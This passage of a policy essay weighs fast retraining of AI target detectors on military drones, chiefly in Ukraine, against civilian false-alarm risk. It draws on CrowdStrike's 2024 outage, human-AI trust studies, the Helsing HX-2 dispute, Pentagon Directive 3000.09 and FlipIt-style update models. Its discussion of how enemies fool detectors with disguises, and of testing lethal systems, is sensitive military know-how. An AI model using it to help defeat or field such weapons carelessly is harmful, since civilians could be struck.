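If a training set put together in a hurry showed stripes only on military trucks, the detector might also identify a road-maintenance lorry with hazard stripes as military. This is one way Branka Marijan's warning about logos on civilian vehicles could come true.

Even a small rise in false alarms matters on a busy road, because most vehicles there are civilian. Suppose 1,000 civilian and 50 military vehicles pass in a day. Before the update, the detector marks 45 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones (1 per cent of civilian traffic). After the update, it marks 48 military vehicles and 30 civilian ones (3 per cent). The detector now finds three more military vehicles, but the civilian share of marked vehicles has risen from 18 to 38 per cent.

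If an operator checks every mark, the main problem is the demand on their attention. They now have to reject 30 vehicles a day, and when tired they may start approving marks after a glance. If the drone attacks without approval, the extra marks lead to strikes on civilians.

Engineers can reduce the problem by adding pictures of civilian vehicles with stripes, logos and bright lettering to the training set. These pictures are easy to find, since no enemy is hiding the vehicles. A team working to a 72-hour deadline could still leave them out, because the soldiers who asked for the update complained about missed trucks.

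### One fault in every drone

One bad file could disable tens of thousands of aircraft that use a standard module such as Skynode S. The best-documented civilian example comes from the American security company CrowdStrike, whose Falcon software checks customers' computers for signs of hacking. Attackers keep changing their methods, so the company sends out small files of new detection rules much more often than it changes the main program.

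On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released one of these files to Windows computers. According to the company's analysis, the new rules used 21 pieces of input, but the program on the computers supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing one. Earlier files had worked because none of them needed the 21st input. An automatic checker should have caught the mismatch, but it had a fault and passed the file. The company then sent the file to all its customers without trying it on a small group first.

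CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million computers by then, including many at airlines and hospitals. Crashed computers often couldn't stay running long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair many by hand. The company later promised to release such files in stages and give customers more control over when they receive them.

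The circumstances of CrowdStrike's faulty update closely resemble those of a rushed detector update. CrowdStrike was responding to an adversary's new methods, and its engineers considered the file routine and were confident after a run of earlier successes. But a crashed computer shows a blue error screen within minutes, while units could fly a faulty detector for weeks before anyone noticed.

### Crews whose experience no longer fits

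People who work with a detector learn where it tends to go wrong. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), the commander of a Ukrainian crew that flies the HX-2, a strike drone made by the German company Helsing, said that the drone can identify targets by itself but can't tell whether they are already destroyed. A crew that knows this will look for burn marks before confirming a target. If an update made the software better at recognising wrecks but worse at telling army trucks from civilian ones, the crew would keep checking for burn marks and might not check whether a truck was civilian.

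In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this effect with workers hired through an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker decided whether 150 objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80 per cent of the time. Workers who accepted Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the correct answer computed, but then they earned nothing.

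At these rates, a worker who always accepted the advice would earn nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning when Marvin erred. Marvin erred according to a simple rule, such as always being wrong about blue squares, and workers found out after each decision whether it had paid off.

Halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. For one group, the update only removed errors, so that Marvin might now be wrong about small blue squares but right about large ones. These workers earned more. For another group, Marvin also began to make mistakes on objects it had previously judged correctly. That group did worse than workers whose AI had received no update, even though anyone who accepted all of the improved Marvin's advice would now have gained about a cent per object. The workers' earlier experience now misled them, and they lost money while they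 relearned the rule.

An army can brief its crews on a new version, which the researchers didn't do for their workers. But relearning would probably still take longer at the front, because the workers got immediate and accurate feedback, while a drone crew that has approved a strike on the wrong vehicle may never find out. Real detectors also rarely err by a rule as simple as "blue squares".

Other research suggests that people are slow to lower their trust. In one study summarised in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), users often kept trusting a model after an update had made it worse. In another, even a bare notice that the model had changed helped to repair trust after failures. A notice to drone crews would be more useful if it were more specific, for example that the new version finds striped trucks but marks buses more often than before.

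Engineers can also train the new model to keep getting right what the old one got right. Bansal and colleagues simulated updates for three tasks, including predicting which hospital patients would die. For each task, they trained one model on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000. The replacements were better overall but preserved only 40 to 76 per cent of the old models' correct answers. These figures probably overstate the problem for a detector that engineers only train further, because its parameters start from the old values.

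The researchers' remedy changes the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on examples the old model got right

λ sets how heavily the training penalises new errors. With a moderate λ, the new models kept more of the old correct answers and lost little accuracy, but a large λ reduced accuracy noticeably. An army would have good reason to set λ fairly high for civilian vehicles, where a new error could kill people, and lower for distinguishing two kinds of army truck.

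### The complaints about Helsing's HX-2

The best-known public dispute about the reliability of an AI-guided drone in Ukraine also concerns the HX-2. On 19 January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Ukraine had paused further orders of the drone. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's evidence, which included a presentation by a unit of the German defence ministry. The drone had trouble taking off, lacked some of its planned AI components, and lost its link to the operator when jammed.

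Only 25 per cent of the drones launched in one Ukrainian unit's frontline tests, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*. Bloomberg's sources blamed the failed launches on the catapult. The German newspaper *Die Welt* put the drone's accuracy at 35 per cent.

Helsing (2026) replied the same day. It said more than six Ukrainian units had asked to order the HX-2, the unit that tested it wanted over 1,000 more, and Ukraine had approved it for use at the front. It also claimed hit rates at or very close to 100 per cent in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. A spokesperson called Bloomberg's main source "unapproved and unverified" in The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*.

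The dispute is hard to settle from outside because Helsing has a commercial interest and Bloomberg's sources were anonymous. Both sets of hit rates could be roughly right if the test ranges had clear skies and little jamming. DW's reporter saw some of the difference that conditions make on a mission near Pokrovsk. The motor failed to start at the first attempt because the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station. The drone took off on a later attempt, but clouds had moved in, the pilot struggled to navigate, and the crew abandoned the test. On their next deployment, in better weather, they hit a truck.

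Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front so far for a fundamental assessment. This is more cautious than its January statement, and probably fairer.

None of these reports attributes the faults to an update. If anything, Helsing's record supports updating. A sergeant in the unit told DW that the company's earlier drone, the HF-1, also did badly at first, but that Helsing responded to feedback and the drone has since hit more than half its targets in the area. In Militarnyi's *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones*, the founder of a Kyiv drone laboratory says that the company updates its Altra software every week to correct errors found in use. It isn't clear how many of these updates include a retrained detector.

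Neither the coverage nor the public accounts of the Hornet and Russia's V2U connect a harmful strike with a rushed update. Such a connection would be hard to prove even if it existed. An investigator would need to know which version was on the drone, recover the video that the detector processed, and run both the old and new versions on it. If the old version ignored a civilian bus and the new one marked it, the update would be to blame. Without a record of the version and the video, the investigator couldn't distinguish the strike from any other mistake.

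### What testing fits into a week

A team that releases a new model every week can't repeat all its field trials each time, but it can keep several easier checks. The easiest is a test on a fixed set of labelled pictures, which every new version must pass. The set should include every disguise the enemy has used, ordinary military vehicles, decoys, and a large collection of civilian objects such as buses, ambulances and farm machinery. Building it takes months of labour, but a computer that processes 100 pictures a second can run 20,000 in under four minutes.

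The team should compare the two versions picture by picture and report the results for each category, because the overall score could improve even if recognition of ambulances got worse. Setting the pass marks before anyone sees the results also helps, since soldiers waiting for the update will press the team to accept a borderline one.

The test set needs many pictures of civilian vehicles. If a detector makes no errors on 300 independent pictures of them, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 per cent, which would mean 10 false alarms a day on a road that carries 1,000 civilian vehicles daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the team needs about 3,000 pictures without an error. Because civilian vehicles change slowly, the team can reuse one large collection for many releases.

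A fixed test set can't include whatever appeared at the front yesterday. To test a new version on current footage, the team can run a silent trial, in which the new version processes live video alongside the current one but operators see only the current one's marks. Engineers then review the cases where the two disagree. Avengers makes about 12,000 detections a week. If a new version disagreed on 2 per cent of them, engineers would have 240 cases to check, which would take two hours at 30 seconds each.

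Silent trials are harder to run on a strike drone than on a server, because the drone's small chip may be too slow to run the old and new detectors at once. The team can use recordings from reconnaissance drones instead, though these show vehicles from different heights and angles than a strike drone would. A silent trial also can't reveal a disguise that fools both versions, because their outputs match.

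The next precaution is to give the update to a few units first. If a fault affects one flight in 50, a trial of 100 flights has an 87 per cent chance of including a failure. For a fault that affects one flight in 500, the chance is only 18 per cent. Such a trial therefore catches blatant faults, such as a model that crashes on one type of chip, but mostly misses rare ones. The first units should use different cameras and fly over different terrain. Someone also has to review their footage, or the team will learn only about faults that crews happen to notice.

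Units waiting for the update remain exposed to the enemy's new disguise. The army can shorten the wait by starting with the units that face the disguise most often, which also gives the fastest evidence of whether the update works.

Finally, each drone can keep the previous model so that a crew can switch back. A 10-megabyte file takes up little storage. The drone could also test the new model on a few stored pictures at start-up and load the old one if the results are wrong. If a team relies on sending out a correction instead, the machines that most need it may be unable to receive it, as happened with CrowdStrike.

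Switching back to the old version restores the blind spot that the update was meant to fix. An enemy who could force drones to load an old version could again use every disguise that worked against it, so a drone should accept a switch only from an authorised person. Switching back also cannot undo a strike on the wrong vehicle, so the checks on civilian objects should come before the update is released.

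Some changes, such as a new camera, still need physical trials. Ukraine's Iron Range service gives manufacturers free access to military test sites with simulated radio interference and feedback from soldiers. In its first year it completed more than 550 of the nearly 750 tests that manufacturers requested, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *One year of the Iron Range*. That is fewer than 11 tests a week for all kinds of weapon, so eleven companies each testing one update a week would fill the schedule. The ministry set up the service for design-stage prototypes, so weekly model updates will have to rely mainly on recorded footage and simulation.

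### What American rules require

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only what an operator has selected. A drone that marks trucks for an operator to choose from counts as semi-autonomous.

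When a weapon is changed after its initial operational testing, the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate" further testing, directed by the department's operational test office. This testing is meant to ensure that critical safety features have not got worse, and it should use automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible. The directive sets no minimum number of test pictures or days, so a fixed test set and a silent trial could satisfy it for a small update, if the test office agreed.

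The directive also requires fast updating. Testers must confirm that a weapon's AI can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must verify that its makers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. The weapon must also work against an adaptive enemy using realistic countermeasures. American policy therefore already requires weapons to be robust when they are fielded, as well as updatable.

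Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. An update can require new approvals if the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier ones no longer apply. Retraining a detector on a new pattern of stripes probably wouldn't require them if the original review assumed that enemies repaint their trucks, but training an anti-vehicle drone to attack people almost certainly would. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior approvals, though they still need testing and legal review. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need.

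These requirements come from the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive, which was still the latest in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it yearly after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

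The memorandum's wording suggests that any revision is likely to favour speed. It told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or restricted human judgement over the use of force. Some barriers should be removed. If a small update to a semi-autonomous drone waits months for a test range when a run on recorded footage would reveal the same faults, the wait protects nobody. The danger is that a revision written to save time will also remove the quick checks.

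### The January 2026 strategy

The memorandum followed an AI strategy that Hegseth sent to Pentagon leaders in January. Shephard Media's *US pledges to become “AI-first warfighting force”* lists the strategy's three areas of focus as warfighting, intelligence and the department's internal operations. One of the strategy's projects, Swarm Forge, is a competition to "discover, test and scale" new ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled weapons. Testing disguises on American detectors would fit that description, and would give engineers examples for training the detectors before an enemy produced them.

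On 9 January Hegseth also ordered a policy under which AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, this implies that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The order concerns how the Pentagon may use models, not how thoroughly it tests them. But a supplier that knows its model is unreliable at some task would have less power to forbid that use, which would make the Pentagon's own testing more important.

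The strategy didn't replace Directive 3000.09, but programmes may not follow it. In October a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Some of the projects it surveyed were for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage, and such systems would need frequent retraining.

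### When does an update need a legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Ukraine and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the Pentagon acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

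The article doesn't mention software updates, and states decide for themselves how to carry out their reviews. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review existing weapons again after modifying them. Taken literally, that could mean a legal review every week. A more sensible test would be whether the update changes anything that the earlier review relied on. If lawyers approved a drone because it attacked only military vehicles and rarely marked civilian ones as targets, a version that marks three times as many civilian vehicles undermines their reasoning, even though the weapon's name and appearance are the same.

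The first legal review could set limits for later versions, such as a list of permitted target classes and a maximum error rate on the civilian test set. Engineers could release an update within those limits without waiting for a lawyer, but anything outside them would need a new review. Lawyers would still have to spot-check the test results, because engineers under pressure would be judging their own work.

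### Recording versions and the cost of delay

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, has proposed another safeguard that takes very little time. In her memo *AI on the Frontline* (2025), she argues that every recommendation from a military AI should carry a record of the time, the model version, the confidence threshold and the supporting evidence, so that commanders and investigators can reconstruct why a strike happened. She cites Ukraine's DELTA as a system that developers update in days while units are fighting.

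These records would help engineers as much as investigators. If complaints about buses came only from units with version 12, the engineers would know where to look and which drones to switch back to an earlier version. A strike drone destroys its own log when it explodes, so it would have to transmit the record before impact or the crew would have to note the version before launch. The text would take up only a few hundred bytes, but the supporting image would take up more.

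Kreps also wants armed forces to agree on how operators respond to confidence scores. A high score might permit immediate action, a medium one would require human review, and a low one would require more information. Frequent retraining complicates such rules, because a score of 0.9 from one version may be less reliable than the same score from the previous version. Engineers would have to check the scores against known answers at every release and adjust the thresholds.

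Kreps uses a 1988 disaster to show that testing the machine isn't enough. The American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 civilians. Investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed and that its crew had misread ambiguous information under stress. No update was to blame, but a crew that has had one day with a new model is less able to interpret its output than one that has trained with it for months.

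Kreps maintains that these proposals would not slow the adoption of AI, which is plausible for keeping records but less so for extra training and human review. Supporters of speed can reply that people also die because of delay. Suppose a new disguise hides rocket launchers that shell a town every day. If engineers spend five more days testing an update that turns out to be fine, the town endures five more days of shelling. Nobody would count the resulting deaths as a software failure, because the army made no change that an investigator could blame. Directive 3000.09 allows for the harm of delay to some extent, since its definition of minimising failure explicitly excludes reducing risk to the lowest possible level by never attacking anything.

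The case for fast updates is strongest where a false alarm does little harm. An interceptor that hunts attack drones in an otherwise empty sky could reasonably get a new model after a few hours of automatic checks. An update to a drone that chooses its own targets on a road full of civilian traffic should wait for much more evidence. Whether the extra days are worth it also depends on how long the enemy's disguise will last. In the meantime, commanders can tell operators to watch for the disguise themselves, which takes one message and no new software.

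## Under what conditions does faster updating win?

The value of faster updates depends on how long each version of a detector works before the enemy finds a way to fool it, and on how long the army takes to replace it. A few extra days of testing matter little if a version usually works for months, but they are a large part of its useful life if it usually works for a week. A simple model can only illustrate how these two times combine, because neither army in Ukraine has published either figure.

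### Two ways to raise the same ratio

Let A be the number of days a detector works before the enemy's next countermeasure spreads, and let L be the update delay. The detector works for A days and fails for L days, then a corrected version arrives and the cycle starts again. The share of time it works is:

share = A / (A + L)

If A is 42 days and L is 14, the detector works for 42 days out of every 56, or 75 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens when one side or the other improves.

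| Situation | A (days) | L (days) | Share of time working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 42 | 14 | 75% |
| Updates arrive twice as fast | 42 | 7 | 86% |
| Detector takes twice as long to defeat | 84 | 14 | 86% |
| Enemy adapts twice as fast | 21 | 14 | 60% |
| Both sides adapt twice as fast | 21 | 7 | 75% |
| Enemy has disguises ready | 3 | 14 | 18% |
| Enemy has disguises ready, updates take a day | 3 | 1 | 75% |

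Halving the update delay (L) has the same effect as doubling the detector's working life (A), because only the ratio of A to L matters. An army can raise that ratio through speed or robustness, and should choose whichever is easier. An army whose updates take six months can probably halve that by cutting paperwork. One that already updates in three days would have to work through the night to save 36 hours, and might gain more by adding a thermal camera to make the detector harder to fool.

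An enemy with several disguises in reserve can bring out the next one as soon as the last stops working, so A might fall to three days. The detector then works only 18 per cent of the time, and updates would have to arrive within a day to restore the original 75 per cent. The one reported case of wartime retraining against camouflage took "days".

### When testing shortens the outage

So far, every update works. Suppose instead that a share q of updates fail and that each failure costs another L days. The army then needs 1/(1 − q) attempts on average, so the expected delay is:

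expected delay = L / (1 − q)

If L is 14 days and a quarter of updates fail, the expected delay is 18.7 days. If two days of testing cut the failure rate to 5 per cent, each attempt takes 16 days but the expected delay falls to 16.8 days. At that failure rate, testing would still shorten the delay even if it took three and a half days.

Testing saves more time if faults are hard to notice, as they often are with detectors. If the army needs 14 days to realise that an update has failed, the expected delay is 23.3 days without testing and 17.6 with it. But a team whose updates rarely fail can test too much. If only 5 per cent fail without testing, and two days of tests cut this to 1 per cent, the expected delay rises from 14.7 days to 16.2.

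### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a detector as either working or not, but a disguise usually lowers the detection rate without reducing it to zero. Suppose a detector finds 80 per cent of ordinary trucks and 20 per cent of disguised ones. With A at 42 days and L at 14, it finds 65 per cent of trucks on average if every truck uses the disguise once it spreads. Halving L to 7 days raises the average to 71 per cent. Keeping L at 14 but using a sturdier detector that still finds half the disguised trucks raises it to 72.5 per cent, even if the enemy defeats that detector just as quickly.

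This second benefit of robustness matters most when the enemy has disguises in reserve. When A is three days, the original detector finds 31 per cent of trucks on average. Halving the delay raises this to 38 per cent, while using the more robust detector raises it to 55 per cent.

The formula also leaves out the harm an update can do. A new version that finds striped trucks counts as a success even if it marks more buses as targets. An army that cares about those errors has reason to test for longer than the expected delay alone would justify.

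The formula also weights every day equally, which is unrealistic. A detector that fails on the first two days of an offensive and works for the next 12 has a good average, but the enemy may have broken through on the second day.

Finally, a single figure for L does not show how updates reach the fleet. *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* (Omelchenko, 2026) examines this problem in company software, using invented but reproducible cases that all have an average delay of 30 days. It calculates how much pressure from an adapting attacker each organisation can absorb before its gaps grow from one release to the next. Compared with releasing fixes continuously, releasing them every two months lowers that limit by about 17 per cent, monthly by 5 per cent and fortnightly by about 1 per cent. Two armies with the same average delay could therefore differ in how well they cope with an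 adapting enemy.

### FlipIt, a game about secret takeovers

Computer-security researchers have long analysed similar races. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of something valuable, such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, and each move has a cost. Players can't see each other's moves and learn who was in control only when they move. A player's score is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moving.

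On the battlefield, the game FlipIt most closely matches the contest over stolen copies of a detector. Switching to a substantially different version makes a stolen copy less useful, whether or not the army knew that the enemy had one. FlipIt is a poorer match for new paint that fools the detector, because the defender's move in the game always restores control at once, while a routine update trained without pictures of the paint may restore nothing.

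Suppose both players move at regular intervals, with random starting times. If the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, then:

defender's share = 1 − (defender's interval) / (2 × attacker's interval)

A defender who moves every 14 days against an attacker who moves every 42 is in control 83 per cent of the time. The figure is higher than the simpler model's 75 per cent because updates go out on schedule, whether or not the defender has noticed a takeover. On average, one arrives seven days after the attacker's move. Against an attacker who moves every three days, the same defender is in control only 11 per cent of the time.

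How often each side should move depends on what moves cost. In the equilibrium that Van Dijk and colleagues work out, neither player can do better by changing pace, and the player with the more expensive moves always scores zero because the cost of moving cancels out the value of the time in control. Their formulas imply that a defender is in control 75 per cent of the time if its moves cost half as much as the attacker's, and 25 per cent if they cost twice as much.

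A defender can also move so often that attacking is no longer worthwhile. Suppose an attacker needs ten days of control to make up for the resources one move takes. If the defender moves more often than every 20 days, the attacker gets less than ten days of control per move on average, and would do better not to attack. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend fast play, but only for a defender whose moves take far fewer resources than the attacker's.

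Whether faster updating wins may depend on the kind of deception. Frequent updates could make exploiting a stolen detector a waste of effort, because Russia would have to study it and then repaint many trucks, while Ukraine might need only to train a different version and send it out. Updates are unlikely to deter a crew with a bucket of white paint, because the crew uses far fewer resources than the people who must film, label, retrain and test in response.

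If the attacker can learn when the defender last moved, it can also exploit predictable updates by moving just after each one and holding control most of the time. Moving at random intervals removes this advantage, and in van Dijk's experiments a fixed wait followed by a random one worked even better. *QFlip* (2019) extends the game to a player who uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to decide when to move. An army should send out an urgent correction as soon as it is ready, but it could release routine versions on irregular dates so that the enemy can't time its repainting to follow them.

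### When to install a security patch

FlipIt has no faulty moves. Research on security patches, the small updates that close holes in software, deals with them directly. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, compared the danger of installing a bad patch with the danger of a break-in. The first falls over time as other users find the faults, while the second rises as more attackers learn about the hole. Leaving aside the labour of installation, their rule is to patch at the earliest time when:

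chance of a bad patch × cost of recovering from it ≤ chance of a break-in × cost of recovering from that

One study estimated the chance of a bad patch from 136 entries in a public catalogue of security flaws from 1999 to 2001. Of these, 112 had a patch, and the makers later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or 18 per cent. Three of the 19 replacements were also faulty. The sample is small and old, but it suggests that an assumed failure rate of 25 per cent isn't absurd, and that a second attempt may fail about as often as the first.

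The same data are a reason to be cautious about quick tests. Half the bad patches took more than 17 days to discover, and one took 500. Those delays come mostly from waiting for complaints, so a team that actively looks for faults should find them sooner. But two days of testing still might not cut failures from 25 to 5 per cent, especially if the faults appear only in unusual weather or on one type of camera.

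Beattie and colleagues suggested installing patches 10 or 30 days after release, because the discovery of faults slowed noticeably at those points. They joked that the advice would work much less well if everyone followed it, since somebody has to install a patch first. An army can't rely on outsiders to go first, which is another reason to start with a few of its own units.

Later research found a much stronger case for speed. *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) compiled data on more than 350 hacking campaigns by 86 skilled groups between 2008 and 2020, then calculated how organisations running five common Windows programs would have fared with different update habits. Compared with installing every update immediately, waiting one month multiplied the odds of a break-in by 4.9, and waiting three months by 9.1.

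Between 14 and 33 per cent of attacks would have succeeded even against those who updated immediately. Some attackers exploit a security flaw before the software's maker has issued a fix, so installing updates faster would not stop them. The battlefield equivalent is a disguise that nobody has photographed yet.

Di Tizio and colleagues also found that most campaigns exploited vulnerabilities that were already public. Attackers didn't need new ones while so many machines remained unpatched. An earlier study cited in the paper found that companies took more than 200 days to update 90 per cent of their machines. Similarly, if only some drones in a fleet have the new detector, an old deception can still fool the rest.

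They found that, among organisations that can't update immediately, a company that updated only after a new vulnerability became public installed just 12 per cent as many updates as one that took every new version, and its odds of a break-in were not significantly different. *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023) states that once an organisation needs a month for testing, installing every update carries the same risk as waiting for a published vulnerability.

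This suggests that an army should either update very quickly or be selective about what it updates. If each release takes a month, it may do better to fix failures caused by disguises it has actually seen and skip minor improvements, each of which could break something. The comparison with software companies is limited, though, because they can look up known flaws in a public catalogue, while an army has to discover a new disguise from its own failures.

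Attackers may also be speeding up. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI will let attackers turn a newly published patch into a working attack very quickly. It advises organisations to measure how long a patch takes to reach all their machines, and then to separate the safeguards that matter from those that remain through bureaucratic inertia. An army that wants to shorten L could start the same way.

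### When is finding and fixing enough?

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when an AI system's defenders can rely on finding successful attacks and repairing the weaknesses. They prove that the defenders will eventually close every gap if four things hold:

- The number of possible attacks is finite.
- Every attack that still works has some minimum chance of discovery in each round of testing.
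- The repair works.
- Later repairs preserve earlier ones.

The time needed depends mostly on the chance of discovery. Suppose an enemy has 20 disguises and the army has at least a 10 per cent chance each week of discovering each one that still works. By their formula, 60 weeks are enough for a 95 per cent chance of having fixed them all. If the weekly chance is 50 per cent, 12 weeks are enough.

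These conditions can easily fail. Defenders have almost no chance of discovering a disguise that leaves no trace in the footage. Some of Bayer's detectors forgot older patches, so earlier repairs didn't last. An enemy can also keep inventing patterns. Majumdar and Chavan show that defenders can then still counter each attack eventually, but there may always be another they haven't countered yet.

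Majumdar and Chavan also simulated a defender who divides money between finding weaknesses before an attack and repairing them afterwards. Faster repair shortened successful attacks but did not make them less likely. They still consider it valuable, since a shorter success is worth less to the attacker and may not justify the effort. But an army that can't tolerate even a short failure has to spend money on finding weaknesses beforehand, for example by paying its own soldiers to paint trucks and try to fool the detector.

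### Wars like the one in Ukraine

Ukraine has unusually good conditions for fast updating. The war has lasted for more than four and a half years, long enough to make improvements worth developing. Drones are used against targets every day, which gives engineers a steady supply of failures to study. Most of the drones are cheap enough that units can lose some while waiting for a correction, and units use up old stock quickly. Many manufacturers also work close to the soldiers who fly their products.

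*Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026) describes this last condition, based on visits to Ukrainian workshops and frontline units. Operators and engineers are often the same people, or know each other through family and friends, and they solve problems in closed group chats. A unit can report a fault to someone who can fix it without going through a procurement office.

The speed of this system depends on what is changing. *Adaptation War*, Mick Ryan's study for the American think tank SCSP, reports that Ukrainian drone units can often update their software daily and change their tactics every week or two. Schwennesen and colleagues put the average innovation cycle at six months, a figure they attribute to the head of a company that makes naval drones. Both accounts could be right, since developing a new product takes longer than altering a program. None of these figures measures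 how long engineers take to retrain a detector.

Other countries can copy only part of this. Branko Ruzic writes in the Army War College study that Ukraine's methods are "not transferable as a peacetime model", because they depend on a threat to the country's existence. Under that threat, officials accept fewer rules, and people volunteer, donate and take personal risks that they would refuse in peacetime. Schwennesen and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but they think other armies can still bring engineers closer to operators and place legal and technical reviewers near the units that modify weapons.

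Their argument about risk usefully tempers enthusiasm for the speed of Ukrainian development. Fast development moves much of the risk of a faulty weapon from the laboratory to the user, who may have only seconds to decide whether to trust the weapon. A country fighting for survival may reasonably accept this, but it is harder to justify for an army on a limited mission abroad, where a mistaken strike could do more harm than a week without the newest detector.

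### Short wars

The long-run average means little in a short war. If the enemy reveals a disguise on the first day of a ten-day war, an update that takes 14 days arrives too late, and the detector fails for the whole war. But if the enemy has no disguise ready and needs 42 days to spread one, the original detector works throughout and the army needs no updates.

Real wars can be this short. Israel and Iran fought for 12 days in June 2025. The 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan lasted 44 days, so an update that took 14 days could have helped for the last 30, provided the enemy had no second disguise. But an army can lose much of its equipment in the first two weeks of such a war, before the update arrives.

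SCSP points out that the country that starts a war also has more time to prepare, while the victim of a surprise attack has to adapt quickly from a disadvantage. An aggressor could test a paint pattern in secret on captured or stolen detectors, then paint its vehicles shortly before crossing the border. The defender can prepare by training its detectors on many invented disguises and, as the German army plans to do, by updating stored drones in peacetime.

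Militaries can prepare their institutions to adapt, as well as their machines. Ryan, drawing on a history by Trent Hone, gives the example of the US Navy after Pearl Harbor. The Navy had spent decades developing ways to learn from exercises and experience. In 1942 these helped it turn the lessons of its first battles into new plans and tactics, overcome Japan's early advantages and then learn faster than its opponent. This supports investing in the ability to adapt, but the Navy had more than three years of war in which to use that ability, and would have gained much less from it in a two-week war.

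### Ships, missiles and scarce data

Ukrainian drones recorded an average of more than 2,200 strikes a day in 2025. A navy or a long-range missile force may fire only a few weapons a month, and many of them send back no picture of the target. If a force fires ten missiles a month and gets one useful image from each, it needs more than two years to collect 250 images.

Rare encounters also make failures harder to discover. In the example of 20 disguises, lowering the weekly chance of discovery from 10 per cent to 1 per cent raises the time needed from 60 weeks to 600, or more than 11 years. Faster retraining would barely change this, because the delay comes from waiting for evidence.

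Exercises can fill part of the gap, but their results may be misleading. Schwennesen and colleagues mention Exercise Hedgehog 2025 in Estonia, where Ukrainian drone operators did very well against a NATO formation. Analysts at the Modern War Institute warned against drawing broad conclusions, partly because the exercise involved far fewer drones than units face in Ukraine. Similarly, a detector that performs well against a friendly navy's camouflage could fail against an adversary's.

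Ukraine's campaign in the Black Sea shows that naval forces can sometimes adapt quickly. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French think tank Ifri, describes how isolated attacks by improvised drone boats grew into a coordinated system with aircraft, missiles and electronic warfare. The system secured Ukraine's export routes but didn't give Ukraine command of the sea. The boats were cheap compared with warships, and the campaign went on for years, so it shared several advantages with the land war. A navy with a few dozen expensive missiles would have far fewer chances to learn.

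Early failures also matter more when weapons are scarce. Ifri contrasts high-end missiles, which have decisive effects but which nobody can produce in large numbers, with light drones that keep up constant pressure. If a force's first 50 cheap drones fail, it can learn from the failure and update the rest, but a force with only 50 missiles would have none left to update after the same number of failures.

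### Can the United States shorten the delay?

The Army War College study contrasts American weapons programmes that take 5 to 10 years with adversaries that adapt in 6 to 18 months. These figures aren't quite comparable, because developing a weapon takes longer than modifying one. It would be fairer to compare how long each country takes to correct a weapon already in service. Ruzic reports that the Russian maker of the Lancet responds to operators' complaints within weeks. The improvements he lists include antennas, warheads and video links, but he doesn't say how long it takes to retrain the Lancet's target-recognition software.

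He expects the American disadvantage to grow over an extended war, as the enemy finds countermeasures faster than the Pentagon can answer them. This fits the simple model, in which a slow updater loses a little more in every cycle. His argument is therefore weaker for a war that ends before the second cycle.

He proposes, among other things, permanent arrangements to test American weapons with allies at war, and ethical review boards that decide within 72 hours instead of six months. Testing with allies would give American engineers pictures of real disguises before their own country has to face them. Faster boards would shorten L by months but keep the review. The 72-hour limit would help only if the board had good evidence.

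Ruzic also wants the Pentagon to measure how long it takes to field each improvement, alongside accuracy and reliability. This would be valuable for detectors, provided officials count from when a disguise first works, not from when an engineer receives a request.

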